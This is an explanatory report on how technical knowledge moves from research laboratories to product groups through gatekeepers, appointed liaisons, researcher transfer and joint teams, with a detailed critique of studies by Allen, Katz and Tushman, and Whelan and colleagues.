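# Technological gatekeepers, liaison roles and researcher rotation in industrial laboratories

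## What problem do gatekeepers, liaisons and rotation address?

Technological gatekeepers, liaison staff and researcher rotation carry technical knowledge between groups through people rather than written reports. They matter most in companies that keep research apart from product development. American industry spent heavily on research in the 1950s. Ellis (1960), in *Liaison Relations in Industrial Research*, a master's thesis at Boston University, cited National Science Foundation figures showing that spending on industrial research and development rose from slightly over $5 billion in 1953 to over $12 billion in 1959. Putting the results to use proved harder than funding the research. Bieber (1969), in *Technology transfer in practice*, wrote that good research in large laboratories was often wasted because no innovation followed. He argued that technology moves mainly through people,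 and that organisation charts and formal reports contribute little. AI companies now face a similar problem when they decide where to place their safety researchers.

### How a company divides its technical work

Companies categorize research and development work differently. This report uses the definitions in *The Influence of Gatekeepers on Project Performance in a Major R&D Facility*, which Katz and Tushman (1980) developed with the managers of a large American corporation's laboratory. Basic research aims to produce new knowledge about an area, or results with a broad range of uses. Applied research uses basic knowledge to address a particular problem and may yield a new concept or component, but one not yet developed for operational use. Development combines existing concepts, perhaps with some new knowledge, into a distinctly new product or process. Technical service makes an existing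 product cheaper or better, or opens a new market for it.

Large firms often give research its own division. The National Academies' *Industrial Attitudes Toward Research* describes interviews at six computer-related companies, the largest of which had a research division of more than 1,000 people. That division received a tenth of the company's R&D budget, funded by a levy on the other divisions. Its director of computer science research estimated that researchers proposed more than 90 per cent of the projects in his section. He judged the purely scientific projects on scientific quality, using signs such as papers and invited talks. A researcher could do very well by those standards even if no product group ever used her results. The receiving group is the development, product or operating group that ought to use a result.

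### Why a finished result goes unused

Ellis saw the problem firsthand at a New England electronics firm, which he gave the pseudonym ABC Electric Company. He had worked with its research division since 1956, and he supplemented his observations with interviews and questionnaires. The firm employed close to 40,000 people, and the research division had about 75 scientists and engineers, supported by 100 technicians. The division's manager could not explain how some projects reached an operating division, telling Ellis, "Word just gets around somehow."

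Part of the trouble was that scientists and manufacturers disagreed about when an invention was ready to leave the laboratory. Scientists could always see one more way to improve it, and at ABC they usually made the decision. Manufacturers wanted it as soon as it met the specification. The operating divisions had also begun to develop their own products, and they often rejected the laboratory's ideas because someone else had thought of them, an attitude engineers call "not invented here". Ellis thought this was perhaps the most important barrier.

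Other obstacles were more mundane. When researchers telephoned an engineer in another division, his supervisor counted the call as time stolen from his regular duties. Engineers who telephoned the laboratory for advice reached the receptionist, who tried to guess which scientist they needed, and the engineers usually gave up. At one point the managers reorganised research into self-contained project groups with their own tools. This ended a long quarrel over who came first in the machine shops, but it isolated the laboratory further, because the shop work had let the divisions see what the researchers were building.

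In the most expensive mistake the thesis describes, engineers designed and built several military communication sets around transistors the research division had developed. The sets were good, but they operated on the wrong frequencies because nobody had asked the company's own government equipment division which frequencies new military equipment used.

A research manager at a much smaller firm, a minicomputer maker that the National Academies interviewers visited, complained that it was hard to get the development staff to listen because the next small product improvement took up all their attention. His group had 11 of the roughly 300 people in research, development and engineering, and nothing it had worked on had yet reached the market.

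Neither account includes a count of how many results went to waste. Ellis also wanted companies to set up formal liaison groups, and he tended to describe each obstacle as one that such a group would remove. His list is still useful because it mixes two kinds of failure that call for different remedies. Some receiving groups did not know about or understand what the laboratory had, while others understood it well enough but did not want it.

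### Communication impedance

Communication impedance is the difficulty two groups have in understanding each other because each defines its problems in its own terms. Katz and Tushman traced it to the private vocabulary that people develop when they work together for a long time, along with a shared sense of what the problem is and what would count as solving it. This saves a great deal of effort inside the group, since colleagues can convey a lot in a few words and rarely misunderstand each other. But an outsider may take the same words to mean something else, and the two sides may not notice.

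A hypothetical company that makes industrial pumps illustrates how this happens. A researcher in its central laboratory develops a ceramic coating that triples the life of a shaft seal on the test bench. Her laboratory uses "adhesion" to mean the force needed to pull the coating off a polished disc, while the pump division uses it to mean whether a strip of tape lifts any coating off a seal that has just been through the factory's wash line. When she reports that adhesion is excellent, the pump engineers conclude that the coating survives washing, try it, and watch it flake. Although her report was accurate by her laboratory's definition, they decide that the laboratory oversells its work, and they are slower to return her next call.

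Expected impedance depends on the kind of work. Universal tasks are defined the same way by specialists everywhere; Katz and Tushman's example was research in glass physics. Local tasks are defined by one organisation's products and habits, and Katz and Tushman included development and technical service among them. Two companies may define what looks like the same engineering problem so differently that a solution from one is of little help to the other. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, which draw on a book by the MIT researcher Thomas Allen, state that outsiders cannot fully understand how an organisation defines its technical problems without understanding its culture. The slides describe this as the main barrier to technology transfer, both between companies and between functions within a company, which would include research and product groups.

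If that is right, the coating's inventor may find it easier to talk to a ceramics professor on another continent than to a pump engineer in the next building. A clearer report on the coating would not help much, because she does not understand the pump division's problem.

Ellis gives some reason for doubt. At ABC he judged that differences in technical language were less serious than the lack of company-wide standards, and the radio failed for lack of one fact that anyone could have understood. "Not invented here" is not a problem of understanding either. Someone who translates well between two groups can lower the impedance between them, but a plant manager who prefers his own products may still decline something he fully understands.

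### Four arrangements

Companies have tried four main ways of getting a result like the coating across.

The oldest of the three, the technological gatekeeper, needs no decision by management. A gatekeeper is a member of a technical group who talks far more than most with both colleagues and sources outside the organisation, and who relays knowledge between them. Allen and Stephen Cohen described the pattern in the 1960s. Suppose the pump division has such an engineer. She keeps up with suppliers and university groups, and her colleagues bring her their questions. Over lunch, a friend from the central laboratory mentions the coating. She asks which adhesion test the laboratory ran, suggests a trial on washed seals, and tells the two engineers whose seals keep failing. They learn of the coating only because that conversation took place. ABC relied on something similar. The inventions that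 did reach its divisions got there through the extra effort of a few capable individuals.

A boundary spanner is anyone with frequent contact across a group's or organisation's boundary, whether or not colleagues use what that person learns. Katz and Tushman insisted on distinguishing boundary spanners from gatekeepers, citing evidence that people with many outside contacts are often isolated within their own group and often perform poorly. Haas (2015), in *Crowding at the frontier*, reviewed more than 100 sources and found that their definitions of boundary spanner, gatekeeper and knowledge broker overlap, so a study with "gatekeeper" in its title may have measured only contacts.

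An appointed liaison is someone management formally assigns to carry knowledge between two groups. The head of the pump division might send an engineer to the central laboratory once a month. That engineer will hear about the coating without relying on a chance conversation at lunch, but the engineers with failing seals will hear about it from him only if they think to ask him. ABC appointed a part-time liaison, a university instructor with little industrial experience and no authority to enforce his recommendations. He visited the projects and built up a huge file of interesting information, but failed to pass it on. Ellis concluded that the company needed a proper liaison team. That may be so, but he had no example of a successful one at ABC.

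Researcher transfer means moving a researcher into a development or product group together with the technology, permanently or for a fixed period. Suppose the inventor of the coating spends a year in the pump division. In her first week she sees the coating peeling from seals as they come off the wash line, and she changes how the factory prepares the surface. Nobody has to translate, since she now knows both meanings of the word, but the laboratory has to do without her for a year. ABC's researchers went further with plastics and special microwave devices, setting up pilot plants and then full manufacturing themselves. Ellis observed that the liaison problem nearly vanishes where scientists set up the production line themselves, which he said was common in Europe. But no existing ABC division worked in those two fields, so there was no receiving group that could refuse the work. The two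 plants are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a researcher arrives in a division that already has its own engineers and products.

Rotation is a looser practice, in which a company regularly moves technical staff between functions during their careers, whether or not they bring a particular result with them. In the pump company, the division's chief engineer might have spent his first five years in the central laboratory and so know what a pull-off test measures. ABC rotated staff too, recruiting scientists into research, moving many of them to other divisions, and filling nearly every division manager's post that way. Those divisions kept rejecting the laboratory's ideas, which suggests that a manager's research experience does not by itself overcome "not invented here".

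In a joint team, researchers and developers work on one project under shared goals while keeping their home departments. The coating's inventor and two pump engineers would draw up a plan together, and it would include the wash-line trial from the first month because one of the engineers would have insisted. At Bell Labs, the research laboratory long associated with the American telephone system, about half the researchers had worked since the early 1990s on joint projects with business-unit colleagues, according to MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs*. Either side could propose a project, each project had milestones and a timetable, and the biggest had up to 50 people. Researchers sometimes moved to the business unit for a while to help launch the product, so Bell Labs combined joint teams with researcher transfer. Such combinations make it hard to tell afterwards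 which arrangement produced the results.

### What counts as a transfer

The obvious measure for comparing these arrangements is the transfer rate, the share of research results offered to receiving groups that those groups adopt. Suppose a laboratory offers the results of 20 finished projects, product groups accept 8, and 5 of those reach the market. The transfer rate is 8 out of 20, or 40 per cent. Counting only products on sale would give 5 out of 20, or 25 per cent, but that figure also reflects competitors' prices, sales forecasts and many other factors that no liaison can influence. The transfer rate, however, overstates a laboratory's success when product groups accept its work and then shelve it.

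The acceptance rate also depends on how many projects the laboratory offers. If the laboratory's managers had held back four doubtful projects and offered only 16, the same 8 acceptances would have produced a rate of 50 per cent without putting any more technology into use.

People who study transfer have had to settle such questions first. In *A study of the factors which affect technology transfer* (Ounjian and Carne, 1987), 24 people from ten organisations within the telephone company GTE agreed on a definition of transfer and then analysed 21 examples involving GTE's laboratories and business units. The textbook chapter *IBM Technology Transfer Cases* describes an earlier study by Cohen and colleagues (1979) of 18 IBM projects, some successful and some not. Collections like these can show how successes differed from failures, but they yield a transfer rate only if they include all the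 projects that the laboratory offered, or a fair sample of them.

Much of the research on gatekeepers doesn't measure whether results are put to use. Katz and Tushman asked seven department managers and two laboratory directors to rate the overall technical performance of the projects they knew, on a seven-point scale from very low to very high. The coating could have earned a seven without ever being used on a pump. For their other main measure, communication, the laboratory's 345 professionals noted whom they had talked to about work, and how often, on one randomly chosen day a week for fifteen weeks. The records were fairly reliable for talk inside the laboratory, where both parties mentioned 68 per cent of the contacts, but nobody could check the contacts outside it. ABC's part-time liaison would have logged many contacts, but a log of this kind doesn't show whether anyone used the research.

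Knowledge may enter the firm from a university, supplier or customer, or move within the firm from a research laboratory to a product division. Katz and Tushman recorded both kinds of contact, and kept communication with the corporation's other divisions, such as marketing and manufacturing, separate from communication with people outside the corporation. However, they identified gatekeepers by their contacts within their own department and outside the corporation. An engineer who often talked with the manufacturing division but had no contacts outside the corporation would not have qualified. Their findings about gatekeepers therefore concern how a laboratory takes in outside technology. Nochur and Allen (1992), in *Do nominated boundary spanners become effective technological gatekeepers?*, studied movement within the firm, where appointed liaisons were meant to bring technologies from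 a major company's research centre into its operating units.

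## How were technological gatekeepers identified?

Thomas Allen's group at MIT arrived at the concept of gatekeepers while studying where engineers get the ideas that end up in their designs. Allen (1968) recalled in *Organizational Aspects of Information Flow in Technology* that the group had spent about five years studying how technologists find information and whether it improves their work. The gatekeeper concept, like Katz and Tushman's later findings, concerns knowledge entering a laboratory from outside.

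### Where engineers got their ideas

Sources of information are hard to compare because projects differ. An engineer who relied on journals may have done badly only because her problem was harder. Allen therefore looked for cases where the government had paid two or three industrial laboratories to work on the same problem. *The Differential Performance of Information Channels in the Transfer of Technology* (Allen, 1966) covers 19 such projects in nine sets. Most were in space engineering, including a vehicle to roam the moon, an orbiting station and a very large antenna for tracking distant spacecraft.

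Allen divided each project into subproblems, such as the design of a subsystem, and gave the lead engineer on each one a form listing the possible solutions. Every week the engineer circled the probability that each solution would be the final choice. An engineer undecided between two would circle 0.5 for both, and by the end one solution was at 1.0 and the others at zero. Allen plotted these estimates over time and used the plot in a long interview to help the engineer remember what had changed and why. He also recorded where each idea had come from. If a trade journal led an engineer to a supplier who filled in the details, he credited both sources equally.

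Six of Allen's eight channels brought the engineers something new from other people or from print. (The other two were their own past experience and their own analysis and experiments.)

| Channel | Ideas received | Ideas accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer (the agency paying for the project) | 132 | 41 | 31% |
| Vendors of components | 101 | 33 | 33% |
| Other outside sources, such as consultants | 67 | 32 | 48% |
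| Literature | 53 | 21 | 40% |
| Technical staff elsewhere in the laboratory | 44 | 24 | 55% |
| The laboratory's other projects | 37 | 20 | 54% |

The engineers got the most ideas from customers and vendors but accepted the smallest share of those ideas. The two channels inside their own laboratory each supplied fewer ideas than any of the other four channels, but the engineers accepted more than half of the ideas from these two.

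Because Allen thought engineers were quite prone to accept ideas from anyone they considered an expert, whether or not the ideas were good, he also asked the government's technical monitors to compare the competing solutions. They preferred one solution in 27 of 82 pairs, and scored the rest as ties or gave no evaluation. Consultants and other outside sources had contributed to two of the 27 better solutions and seven of the 27 worse ones. The laboratory's other projects had contributed to six of the better solutions and two of the worse. The difference was larger when Allen counted every idea the engineers had considered, including those they rejected. Other company projects had suggested 15 per cent of the ideas considered by engineers with better solutions, and 3.5 per cent of those considered by engineers with worse ones.

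Only eight of the 54 rated solutions drew on the laboratory's own staff or projects without any contribution from vendors or outside experts. Seven of those eight were the better of their pair, but these numbers are small.

Engineers accepted almost half of what outside experts suggested, and the teams that relied on those experts tended to produce weaker designs. Allen had found a similar pattern in an earlier study of 15 competitions for research contracts, where heavier use of outside sources went with lower-quality proposals in 14 of them. He did not conclude that outside advice does harm. The laboratories that used outside sources most had small technical staffs and were probably asking for help because they lacked the knowledge themselves. The help didn't make up for this, and Allen blamed communication impedance because he thought outsiders were unlikely to be less well informed than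 colleagues.

Hagstrom studied 179 prominent university researchers and found that those who communicated more outside their departments also published more, which seemed to contradict Allen. Allen replied that Hagstrom had counted only communication within each researcher's discipline, where specialists share a vocabulary even if they work at different universities. An engineer who telephones someone outside the company lacks that shared vocabulary. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it remained an inference because Allen had not measured anyone's vocabulary.

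If the problem was translation, someone who knew both vocabularies could convey ideas from one group to the other. Allen called such people "technological gatekeepers" and suggested that outsiders with something to offer a laboratory should contact them first. At this stage he wrote only of their "possible existence", and he identified none in his data on the 19 projects.

### Drawing the network

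To find gatekeepers, Allen needed to know who talked to whom. He and Stephen Cohen adapted sociometry, a technique for mapping the ties in a group, which social scientists had used since at least the 1930s.

Suppose a researcher wants to find the gatekeepers among 20 engineers in the pump division of the hypothetical company described earlier. On randomly chosen days over several months, she asks each engineer which colleagues they talked to that day about technical matters, as Katz and Tushman did. A quicker method is to ask each engineer once to name everyone they discuss technical issues with at least once a week. She then draws a dot for each engineer and a line between each pair who talk, perhaps keeping only the lines that both people reported. The engineers with the most lines are the high communicators, or "stars". Researchers commonly take the top fifth, which here is four people.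 Next, she ranks all 20 by their contact with sources outside the company and again takes the top four. Anyone on both lists counts as a gatekeeper.

The top-fifth cutoff is a convention, and it would produce four stars even in a division where everyone talked about equally. The overlap between the two lists is more informative. If the same four engineers top both, the division has four gatekeepers, or 20 per cent of its staff. But if talking to colleagues had nothing to do with having outside contacts, each of the four internal stars would still have a one-in-five chance of being on the outside list, so the researcher should expect to find about one gatekeeper by luck.

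In their 1969 article on two research and development laboratories, Allen and Cohen compared the stars, who supplied their colleagues with information, with everyone else. The stars either made more use of people outside the organisation or read more of the literature. This was an empirical finding, since a star could have been merely sociable. Later researchers who used two cut-offs made outside contact part of the definition, so they tested how many people met it. Allen and Cohen also found that social relations and the organisation of work both shaped who talked to whom.

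This pattern led to the idea of a two-step flow, in which outside knowledge first reaches a few people through their reading and contacts, and they pass it on to colleagues who have little outside contact.

Allen and Cohen were impressed by how well this unplanned system worked. They wrote of one large aerospace firm that anyone trying to design an optimal system for importing and spreading technical information would struggle to improve on the existing one, according to *Analyzing R&D Knowledge Flows In The Flat World* (Whelan, Donnellan and Golden, 2009). That was a strong claim to base on a map of conversations, and researchers didn't test whether projects with gatekeepers performed better until more than a decade later.

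### Who the gatekeepers were

Allen went on to study more laboratories and collected the results in his 1977 book, *Managing the Flow of Technology*. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare that draw on the book compare high communicators with other staff. High communicators read significantly more refereed journals in nine of ten laboratories. They also had significantly more regular, informal contact with people outside the organisation in all seven laboratories with data on such contact. With this many laboratories, the pattern Allen and Cohen found is unlikely to be peculiar to the two they studied.

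According to the slides, gatekeepers were also among the best technical performers in the organisation. Most were first-level supervisors or had no supervisory job, and few held higher management posts. They were also rare on the technical ladder, the separate promotion track that some companies keep for engineers who don't become managers. They were approachable, and everyone knew who they were. Whelan and colleagues, summarising the same early research, add that gatekeepers seldom had less than five years in the organisation, because it takes time to build up contacts. They also presented more papers at technical conferences.

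It is less clear what makes someone a gatekeeper. Very good engineers attract questions from colleagues and invitations from outside, so their wide reading and contacts may result from being good at the job. Engineers who are consulted often also have more reason to keep up with the journals. A manager could use the profile to guess who the gatekeepers are, but giving an average engineer a journal subscription and a travel budget might not make them a gatekeeper.

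Allen's work with Piepmeier and Cooney on international gatekeepers, published in 1971 and also covered in the MIT slides, shows that outside contact alone does not make someone a gatekeeper. Engineers and scientists visiting from other countries had a great deal of foreign contact, but too little contact with people in the country where they were working to qualify. They were boundary spanners with few ways to pass on what they knew. The international gatekeepers tended to be people who had worked abroad and come home.

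Taylor (1977), in *A longitudinal analysis of technical communication in research and development*, examined whether the gatekeeper role, which depends on personal contacts, survived reorganisation in one high-technology laboratory. The study used data on 184 engineers over five years. In that time the laboratory changed its structure, gave engineers new technical assignments and altered the membership of groups, but Taylor's results on who the gatekeepers were and how information flowed stayed consistent. The role therefore seems to have belonged largely to the people rather than to their posts or projects, at least while they stayed in the same laboratory. Their colleagues already knew whom to ask and could go on asking after the changes. Taylor's data don't cover gatekeepers who joined another company, where they would have to start again with people who did not know them.

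### Gatekeepers after the web

When Allen did his research, an ordinary engineer had to make an effort to learn about developments outside the company. By the 2000s, anyone with a web browser could do so in minutes, and some researchers suggested that gatekeepers might matter less. Whelan, Teigland and colleagues, in *How Internet technologies impact information flows in R&D; reconsidering the technological gatekeeper*, began with the idea that the role might have disappeared.

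In early 2008 Whelan and colleagues surveyed a 76-person development group at the Irish subsidiary of an American medical devices company. They asked the weekly question about colleagues, and also how often each person used outside contacts, the internet and academic publications. They then applied the top-fifth cut-off to both measures. Four people, or 6 per cent of the group, were high on both and qualified as gatekeepers. Another ten were high only on outside information, ten only on contact with colleagues, and 46 on neither. By Whelan and colleagues' account, Allen had found almost 20 per cent, because nearly everyone he identified as high on internal contact was also high on outside information.

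The other survey, by Whelan, Donnellan and Golden, gave a similar result at a smaller Irish firm that designs devices for other manufacturers. Of the 38 people who replied, two were gatekeepers.

The people who brought in the most outside information were often on the edge of the network. In *Web-Enabled Boundary Spanners and Their Role in the Knowledge Flow Network*, Whelan, Donnellan and colleagues (2009) calculated that members of the 76-person group averaged 4.3 mutually confirmed contacts with colleagues. Nine of the 14 heaviest users of outside information had fewer. The 14 must include the four gatekeepers, who by definition had many internal contacts, so the nine were all among the other ten.

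Whelan and colleagues concluded that the gatekeeper's job had split between people who gather information and a largely different set who spread it. Harada had found the same separation at a Japanese machine tool firm in 2003, and had inferred that the gatherers passed what they learned to the spreaders. Whelan and colleagues objected that communication statistics alone could not establish this sequence, so they also interviewed 11 members of the Irish group.

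Their interviews give a plausible account of how the relay worked. One of the gatherers explained that she could find almost anything online, but that sorting out what was useful left her little time to build contacts inside the company. When she found something new that she couldn't use herself, she told Dan (the researchers' name for a colleague) because he knew what everyone was working on. People like Dan then emailed the colleagues most likely to care. They had to make their case in two or three sentences, since many engineers read only the preview of a message before deleting it. Anyone interested came to talk in person, and in these conversations people worked out how to use the information.

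The drop from 20 to 6 per cent understates the difference from Allen's laboratories. If outside information and internal contacts had been unrelated in the 76-person group, about three of the 70 people who replied would have been in the top fifth for both by chance. The researchers found four. At the smaller firm they found two, where chance would have produced one or two. Being well connected was therefore almost unrelated to being well informed about the outside world in these two groups, whereas well-connected engineers in Allen's laboratories were very likely to be well informed.

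It is harder to show that the web was responsible. Whelan and colleagues counted internet use as a form of outside contact, and 79 per cent of the external stars in the larger group used it every day, while only 21 per cent consulted an outside colleague that often. Allen's figures covered journal reading and personal contact, so an engineer who spends an hour each morning on industry websites could be an external star by the newer measure but not by Allen's. Nobody measured the same group before and after it got the web. Some division of labour also seems to be older than the internet, since a 1969 conference paper by Allen compared three very different roles in acquiring outside information and spreading it within a laboratory.

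The people identified also differed somewhat from the earlier profile. Few of Allen's gatekeepers held higher management posts, but the stars in the 76-person group were as likely to be senior managers as engineers. Technicians were seldom stars of any kind. Both external stars whom Whelan and colleagues interviewed had finished doctorates within the previous two years, and each knew one technical field in depth.

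Two groups in one industry are too few to show how common the split is, and Whelan and colleagues did not claim that they were enough. Still, a manager who looks only for people high on both measures could miss most of those who bring in outside knowledge or pass it around. In the larger group, that manager would have found four people and missed 20.

### What a map of conversations leaves out

A line on one of these maps means that two people say they regularly discuss technical matters. It doesn't show what they discussed, which of them learned something, or whether anyone acted on it. The maps also miss some conversations. In the 76-person group, six people did not reply, and another six appeared isolated because none of the contacts they named had named them back. Allen's 1966 method was much slower, but it followed each idea from its source to the engineer's decision to accept or reject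 it. Network maps let researchers cover a whole laboratory, but without that information.

A single line between two dots on the map can represent a complicated exchange, as a case from Whelan and colleagues' interviews shows. An engineer in the Irish group learned that toothpaste manufacturers had begun using a new plastic for their containers, and thought it might make catheters more flexible. The group built numerous prototypes, but none worked well enough. The engineer then consulted a colleague, whom the researchers call Chris, who had many internal contacts and very little exposure to outside sources. Chris noticed an unusual technique used to make one of the prototypes and suggested using it to crimp stents, the small tubes that hold an artery open. It worked very well, and the group applied for a patent. The outside information had not led to a better catheter, but the group had worked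 out the useful technique while trying to apply it.

A network map also cannot show whether people use their contacts, so someone who ignores half of them could look as valuable as someone who uses them all. In *Bridging the Gap*, Tartari, Ter Wal and colleagues (2024) studied scientists whose job was to link industry and academia. They argued that many such people identify more strongly with one world and turn mainly to their contacts there, whatever the problem requires. Their studies, which included two field experiments, supported this. People who readily adjust their behaviour to the situation were the exception and drew on contacts in both worlds.

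The maps also leave out conversations with people outside the surveyed group. Members of the Irish group worked on project teams with people from marketing, process development and operations, who would have to manufacture and sell whatever the group designed. Whelan and colleagues surveyed only the research and development staff, so their map shows none of the staff's conversations with these teammates.

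## Do projects with a gatekeeper perform better?

A few case studies, including Project SAPPHO, a University of Sussex comparison of successful and failed innovations, had suggested that projects do better with a gatekeeper. But when Katz and Tushman reviewed the literature in 1980, they found virtually no direct evidence. They compared the projects in a single corporate laboratory and found that managers rated development projects higher, but research projects lower, if they had a gatekeeper.

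### Sixty projects in one laboratory

The laboratory was separate from the rest of its corporation and employed 735 people. Katz and Tushman sampled the conversations of 345 professionals, each of whom belonged to only one of about 60 projects. The response rate over the fifteen weeks was 93 per cent. Katz and Tushman classed as gatekeepers those who were in the top fifth for both contact within the department and contact outside the corporation.

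Twenty projects had a gatekeeper and 40 did not. Katz and Tushman's other figures suggest that each of the 20 had only one, which would make gatekeepers about 6 per cent of the professional staff. They would then have been as rare in this laboratory, before the web existed, as in Whelan and colleagues' Irish medical devices group. Chance alone would have put about 14 people on both of the lists used to identify gatekeepers.

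The staff also reported what kind of work their projects did, and Katz and Tushman used these reports to sort the projects into research, development and technical service. The research group was more applied than its name suggests, as an earlier paper on the same laboratory, *Communication Patterns, Project Performance and Task Characteristics* (Katz and Tushman, 1979), reported that none of the projects qualified as basic research.

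In *External Communication and Project Performance*, Katz and Tushman (1979) list some of the criteria the managers used to rate the projects: schedule, budget and cost, innovativeness, adaptability, and the ability to cooperate with other parts of the organisation. An average of 4.7 managers rated each project, and each manager gave it a single overall score on the seven-point scale.

Katz and Tushman based their predictions on communication impedance. A gatekeeper who can translate should help in development and technical service, where the work is local, but research projects should not need one. They also predicted that research projects with gatekeepers would perform worse, although not needing a gatekeeper doesn't really explain why having one would do harm.

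### Better ratings in development, worse in research

Across the whole laboratory, projects with a gatekeeper were rated only slightly higher than those without one, averaging 4.70 compared with 4.53. The gap of 0.17 is small relative to the ratings' standard deviation of about 0.7, and Katz and Tushman found that it was not statistically significant.

The relation between having a gatekeeper and a project's rating depended on the kind of work. In development, the correlation was 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In research it was −0.47. If ratings varied as much within each kind of work as they did overall, development projects with a gatekeeper scored about 0.8 points higher than those without, and research projects with a gatekeeper scored about 0.7 points lower. These differences largely cancelled out in the overall average.

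Technical service projects with and without a gatekeeper did not differ significantly in performance, which was surprising because technical service is also local work. Katz and Tushman suggested afterwards that these projects use mature technology that senior managers understand well, so outside information can reach the engineers through the ordinary chain of command. Development projects use newer technology, and the people who understand it best are usually on the project. This explanation is plausible, but Katz and Tushman had no data on what senior managers knew or passed down. The abstract of *External Communication and Project Performance*, the version that *Management Science* published in 1980, describes gatekeepers as a link for locally oriented projects in general, but the performance ratings support that only for development projects.

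### Outside contact with and without a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper could help a project by bringing in information and passing it on. Katz and Tushman thought gatekeepers might also make their colleagues better at dealing with outsiders. To test this, they examined how each project's amount of outside contact related to its rating. They then repeated the calculation without the gatekeeper's contacts or, in projects that had no gatekeeper, without the supervisor's.

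| Kind of project | Gatekeeper? | Number of projects | Correlation of rating with all members' outside contact | Same, leaving out the gatekeeper or supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Yes | 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Research | No | 9 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Development | Yes | 8 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Development | No | 15 | −0.45 | −0.21 |
| Technical service | Yes | 7 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Technical service | No | 16 | −0.19 | −0.03 |

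More outside contact was associated with worse ratings in development projects without a gatekeeper and better ratings in those with one. In projects with a gatekeeper, the correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.55 when Katz and Tushman left out the gatekeeper's own conversations. The better-rated projects were those whose other members also talked to outsiders, which suggests that gatekeepers did more than bring in information themselves. If that had been their only contribution, leaving out their conversations should have weakened the correlation.

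The hypothetical pump company shows how this might happen. An engineer hears from a supplier about a new sealing compound with excellent adhesion. On a team without a gatekeeper, she orders a batch and spends a month on it, but it peels off in the wash line because the supplier's adhesion claim referred to a different test. On a team with a gatekeeper, she talks to him before she calls the supplier. He tells her which test suppliers usually quote and what to ask for instead. She then makes the call herself and gets something the project can use, and next time she may not need his advice.

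Katz and Tushman had no direct evidence of such coaching, because they recorded who talked to whom and how often, but not whether anyone became better at communicating.

Research projects with more outside contact also had better ratings, whether or not they had a gatekeeper. This fits the idea that researchers can talk to outsiders without a gatekeeper to translate, but it makes the lower ratings of research projects with gatekeepers harder to explain. Katz and Tushman's 1979 version suggested that gatekeepers might hinder their colleagues' outside contacts in research. Its evidence was the difference between 0.37 and 0.70 in the last column, figures based on five and nine projects.

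### Why supervisors were not a substitute

Katz and Tushman's results suggest that, in development and technical service, a company can't replace gatekeepers just by having each project's existing supervisor keep up with outside technology. When the supervisor was not a gatekeeper, more outside contact by the supervisor tended to go with a lower project rating. The correlation was −0.34 in technical service. When the supervisor was also a gatekeeper, the correlation was 0.77 in technical service and 0.37 in development.

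They again attributed this to communication impedance. A supervisor's authority helps her get things done inside the company, but it doesn't help her understand what a supplier means by "adhesion". She misunderstands outsiders as easily as her engineers do, and her misunderstandings may do more damage because she can commit the whole project to them.

About three-quarters of the gatekeepers were supervisors. The other five or so were too few for Katz and Tushman to analyse separately. A development project "with a gatekeeper" was therefore usually one whose supervisor was unusually well connected both inside and outside the company. Such a supervisor may also have been better at planning or at choosing staff. The study can't show whether projects would have been rated the same if an ordinary engineer had had those contacts instead.

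### How much the numbers can bear

Dividing 60 projects by kind of work and by the presence of a gatekeeper leaves very small groups. Only five research projects had a gatekeeper. If unrelated problems had lowered the score of one of those five by two points, the group's average would have fallen by 0.4, more than half of the estimated gap.

Katz and Tushman did not report margins of error, but the correlations and the number of projects are enough to approximate them. For the 23 development projects, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from 0.12 to 0.76, so the true relation could be anything from barely noticeable to very strong. For the 14 research projects, it runs from −0.80 to 0.08, which includes zero. The study is therefore weak evidence that research projects with gatekeepers perform worse. It is stronger evidence that the relation between gatekeepers and performance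 differs between research and development, because the two intervals do not overlap.

The results on outside contact are even less certain. In the eight development projects with a gatekeeper, the correlation was 0.31, with an interval from about −0.50 to 0.83. In the 15 without one, it was −0.45, with an interval from −0.78 to 0.08. Katz and Tushman reported that the two correlations differed at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent. The 0.77 for technical service supervisors who were gatekeepers was based on five people.

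Their significance levels also appear to come from one-sided tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. On a two-sided test, chance would produce a research correlation at least as strong as −0.47 about 9 per cent of the time, so the result would miss the usual significance threshold. A one-sided test is reasonable if the researchers chose the direction before seeing the data. But by January 1979 Katz and Tushman had already analysed contacts and ratings from this laboratory and reported that research projects did better when outside professional contact was spread among their members, while development projects did better when a few people handled most of the contact with consultants. Their predictions about gatekeepers, in a paper dated July 1979, followed the same pattern, so the data were not an independent test of them.

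In the July version, Katz and Tushman also divided the projects at the median into stable and changing groups, based on how quickly staff said the skills and information their projects needed were changing. In both groups, development projects with gatekeepers were rated higher than those without, and research projects with gatekeepers were rated lower. Neither result came entirely from one group, which is mildly reassuring, but the check reused the same projects in smaller groups, so it is not new evidence. Katz and Tushman described the paper's findings as not conclusive.

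An article by Allen, Tushman and Lee (1979) should not count as a second test, because it probably used the same laboratory as Katz and Tushman's study. Tushman worked on both studies, and Katz and Tushman thanked Allen for collaborating on their project. The article also compared research, development and technical service, and Katz and Tushman cited it to support the idea that outside information reaches the more routine projects through senior managers. They described it as only inferential support for the value of gatekeepers.

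A new study would need about 85 projects of one kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Few companies have that many development projects in one laboratory, so researchers would probably have to combine several laboratories, whose managers might use a seven-point scale differently.

### What else could explain the pattern

Even a precise correlation would not show that gatekeepers caused the better ratings. Successful development projects may attract suppliers who want to take part, and their engineers may get more invitations to speak elsewhere. Managers may also put their best-connected people on the projects they expect to succeed. Katz and Tushman acknowledged in their January paper that good performance might lead to more communication, and thought the two probably reinforced each other.

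Development projects with many outside contacts but no gatekeeper may also be rated poorly because engineers ask for help when their project is in trouble. Allen had suspected something similar in 1966, when he found that the laboratories relying most on outside sources seemed to lack the knowledge themselves. In a troubled project with a gatekeeper, the engineers could take their problem to him rather than telephone people they hardly know. Outside contact would then be a sign of trouble only in projects without a gatekeeper. This would produce much the same correlations even if talking to outsiders did no harm and gatekeepers did not coach anyone.

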